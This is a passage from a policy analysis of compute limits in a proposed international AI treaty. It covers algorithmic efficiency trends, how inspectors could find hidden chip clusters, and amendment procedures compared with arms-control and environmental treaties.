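| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold, which MIRI rounds to 3 | 4.4 years (4.2 at threefold) |
| Combined benchmarks, most capable models | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Combined benchmarks, models with the most efficient methods | 9-fold | 2.1 years |
| Highest figure in MIRI's 2026 review | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The last row comes from *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), which gives a range of 3 to 60 for published estimates. That range is so wide that a treaty drafter can do little with it except avoid relying on any single value.

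The rate may also depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that two changes could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Both helped large runs more than small ones. If that pattern continued, the requirement would fall more slowly for developers held to a low limit. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that a long-lasting limit on compute might lead researchers to develop methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

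MIRI's numbers are already out of date. It assessed 10^24 FLOP against the methods of August 2025. If compute requirements fell threefold a year over the next sixteen months, a 10^24 FLOP run in December 2026 would achieve what took about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP in August 2025, slightly more than the training compute of DeepSeek-R1. If they fell sixfold a year, the equivalent would be 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

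A working ban on research into better methods would slow the fall. At MIRI's rate, the hundredfold fall would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2 if every improvement took twice as long. Barnett thinks that some limits on research would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months, and that algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse. Researchers in countries outside the agreement could continue their work, but MIRI expects that a state with few chips would need many years of such research to cancel out the members' advantage in computing power.

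### Whether inspectors could enforce a lower limit

Lowering a limit achieves little if inspectors can't find the chips that could be used to exceed it. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. For each task they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which the available measures stop working.

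They find no such point for chips already under monitoring. Inspectors know where those chips are, can watch each one, and can cut power to the whole site in the worst case. A lower threshold makes enforcement more expensive because more people have the means to break the agreement, but it doesn't make any particular chip harder to watch.

Tracking new chips also remains possible at low thresholds because so few companies make them. If inspectors can't follow a factory's output, the authorities can stop its production. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even if a simpler, secret factory became good enough, it would be bigger and easier to notice than the data centres inspectors would have to find at the same threshold.

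Finding hidden chips is the first task to fail because data centres differ from other buildings mainly in their cooling equipment, and smaller sites can use ordinary cooling equipment.

| H100s at the site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building this small | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and supermarkets | 12 days |
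| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 4 months |

Most of the evidence for satellite detection comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies images of buildings. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Electricity records also stop being useful for detection below about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts. Millions of ordinary American businesses are also in the size range of a 100-kilowatt site.

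Sales and company records cover more chips than searches for facilities do, but they often don't show where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified the facilities that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 3 million. The share is low partly because Epoch looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each.

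The smallest site that satellites reliably find is 625 times the size of MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters, so satellites alone could support only a much higher training limit. At the speed MIRI assumes, a site with just under 10,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, and inspectors who relied on satellites could not rule out a secret run of that size. Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP would be easier to enforce, because the same site would need more than three years to reach it. But if training efficiency tripled each year, then after about one year the site could match a 10^27 FLOP model by training for one year.

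For everything between 16 and 10,000 chips, MIRI's draft has to rely on sales records, inspections, interviews and informants. These may work well against a company, whose suppliers and staff can talk to the authorities, but a government that hides its own chips can pressure the people who would report them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if the owner actively concealed them, although they consider the upper end difficult to hide.

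Their analysis has important limits, most of which they state themselves. The figure of 10,000 is based on one piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They leave out gaming cards and ordinary processors, legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They also assume there is an adequate system for monitoring known chips and tracking new ones. Their comparison shows that detection is the task most sensitive to a falling threshold, but it doesn't show that the other two tasks would succeed.

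If the parties did track all new chips, they would have to find hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. A secret stock would also shrink as chips wore out, but better methods could easily outweigh this. If half of a hidden stock failed within four years while the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, the remaining half would be as useful as about 40 times the original stock at signature. A stock that was too small to matter at signature could therefore become dangerous even if its owner added no chips.

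### Four ways to change a definition

MIRI's draft gives the power to make the fastest changes to the Director-General, who heads its technical body. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of covered clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and each council member has a veto. The United States or China could therefore end an emergency change by withholding approval.

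The draft also doesn't explain how people should comply with a change that may be temporary. Suppose the Director-General lowers the cluster limit from 16 H100s to eight in the agreement's third year. A laboratory with 12 would have to move them to a declared site, but the draft's 120-day period for doing so starts when the agreement enters into force, so the deadline would have passed years earlier. If the council then withheld approval, the laboratory could take its chips back a month after moving them. Governments update their chip registers every 90 days, so the registers might not show that the chips had moved.

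The Chemical Weapons Convention separates amendments from technical changes. An amendment fails if any party votes against it. To change the lists of chemicals, a party instead submits a proposal, which the head of the convention's organisation evaluates before the executive council makes a recommendation. If the council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.

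The parties first used this procedure to add chemicals after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Novichok agents were not on the convention's lists, although a Soviet chemist had published structures for them in 2008. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them. Russia objected and made its own proposal, and in November 2019 the conference adopted revised versions of both by consensus. The additions took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning.

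This delay did limited harm because the convention already banned any toxic chemical used as a weapon. Listing the Novichok agents added duties to declare them and accept inspections. Two months after the new lists took effect, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent. The convention's organisation found that the agent resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not itself listed. The general ban still covered it. An AI agreement would depend much more on keeping its numbers current, because its general ban on superintelligence would have no test that inspectors could apply.

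Under START and New START, American and Russian officials met in commissions to settle practical questions. New START's commission could change the treaty's protocol without a formal amendment, as long as the change didn't affect substantive rights or obligations. An AI commission with the same powers could agree on how to convert 32-bit operations to 16-bit ones, but it probably couldn't lower a training limit.

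Either side could also raise the question of a new kind of weapon in the New START commission. In 2018 Russia presented several, including a nuclear-powered torpedo, which it maintained the treaty did not cover. The commission had no power to overrule Russia. Russia postponed a commission meeting planned for November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later, which left no working forum for such disputes.

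Governments can change their own export rules much faster. The United States took a year to close the A800 loophole, and it told NVIDIA to apply part of the new rule immediately, about three weeks before it was due to take effect. But a government can loosen its rules just as quickly. The United States told NVIDIA that it would grant licences for the H20 three months after it began requiring them. This is tolerable in export controls, which a government adopts for its own purposes. Under a mutual limit, if one party could raise its own threshold, the others would have little reason to keep theirs.

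### Flexibility against consent

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China can amend any article if they both agree. The other parties may suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. A country that signed when the limit was 10^24 FLOP could later be bound by a limit of 10^22. Leaving would mean surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters. Many governments would hesitate to sign on those terms, even if they accepted the original limit.

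American courts might also refuse to enforce definitions changed after signature. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that later decisions by countries under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, were not law that American courts could enforce. The court saw constitutional problems in letting an international body make such law. Congress could pass a statute that adopts future changes to an AI agreement, but opponents would probably challenge it on similar grounds.

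A rigid text avoids these problems but encourages people to design around it, as NVIDIA did with the A800. A fixed training limit is even easier to get around, because developers with better methods could stay under it without designing a special product or hiding anything.

Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The rule does protect the numerical limit, but if methods improve threefold a year, by the first review conference a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP at signature. A government that wanted looser limits would only have to veto every proposal to tighten them. The case for the consensus rule therefore depends on the research ban working well.

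The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise. A two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical that the treaty already controls, and the change binds every party without new ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2007 the parties used the faster procedure to bring forward the phase-out of one group of chemicals by ten years. Governments could accept this more easily because industry was developing substitutes, whereas a company barred from training large models has no comparable substitute for computing power.

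An AI agreement could similarly let its technical body lower thresholds within fixed limits. For example, the body could be allowed to lower the training ban's threshold to 10^23 FLOP and the cluster limit to eight H100s, with anything stricter requiring an amendment. Before signing, governments would know the strictest terms the body could impose. But if better methods cut the compute needed for training threefold each year, they would use up the tenfold margin in the training threshold in about two years.

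### Staged limits and automatic adjustment

Parties can also consent to future changes in advance if the original text includes them. An appendix to MIRI's draft schedules chip registration in stages, starting with the largest sites, although this schedule conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the articles.

| Deadline | Clusters that authorities should have found |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 H100-equivalents |
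| Day 10 | More than 1,000 |
| Day 100 | More than 100 |
| Year 2 | More than 16 |

Starting with large sites would bring most chips under monitoring quickly, because a few sites hold most of them. It would also make the first duties easy to check. However, smaller clusters would become more useful before the agreement covered them. At signature, 100 H100s could train a model that requires 10^24 FLOP in about four months. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold a year, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 13 days by the end of the second year. Sixteen H100s could do it in less than three months.

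Governments may also never reach the later stages. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were difficult to detect. In 1996 negotiators finished a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but it still hasn't entered into force.

An automatic rule could lower the training limit by a fixed factor every year. If the parties chose a factor of three, the limit would fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years. The parties would not have to negotiate each step, and developers could plan ahead. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, the limit would be 16 times too loose after four years. If the research ban stopped nearly all progress, the same schedule would forbid more and more harmless models. A fixed schedule would also not adjust for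 a sudden advance such as the transformer.

The parties could instead base each adjustment on tests. Article XIII of MIRI's draft lets the technical body evaluate models from declared training runs to see whether its thresholds need revision. However, declared runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved methods. Tests on those models would show how well the approved methods worked, but would miss a better method found by a secret project. A formula based only on these results might leave the limit unchanged when the parties most needed to lower it.

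A more promising rule would lower the limit on schedule unless the council agreed by consensus to keep it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar mechanism, called snapback. If a participant reported serious non-compliance, UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, thirty days of inaction cancels an emergency limit.

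Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month. Russia and China rejected the move as legally invalid. A country that can't veto an automatic change can still refuse to carry it out, and the United States or China would be hard to compel. But under the rule, a government couldn't quietly block every reduction. To keep the old limit, it would have to persuade its rival or openly break the agreement.

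Automatic reductions would also need a floor. If the training limit fell to 10^22 FLOP, the parties would have to lower the cluster limit to about a sixth of one H100, or half a gaming card, to make a forbidden run take two years again. Inspectors would then have to search homes and offices. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers is possible and consider it morally undesirable.
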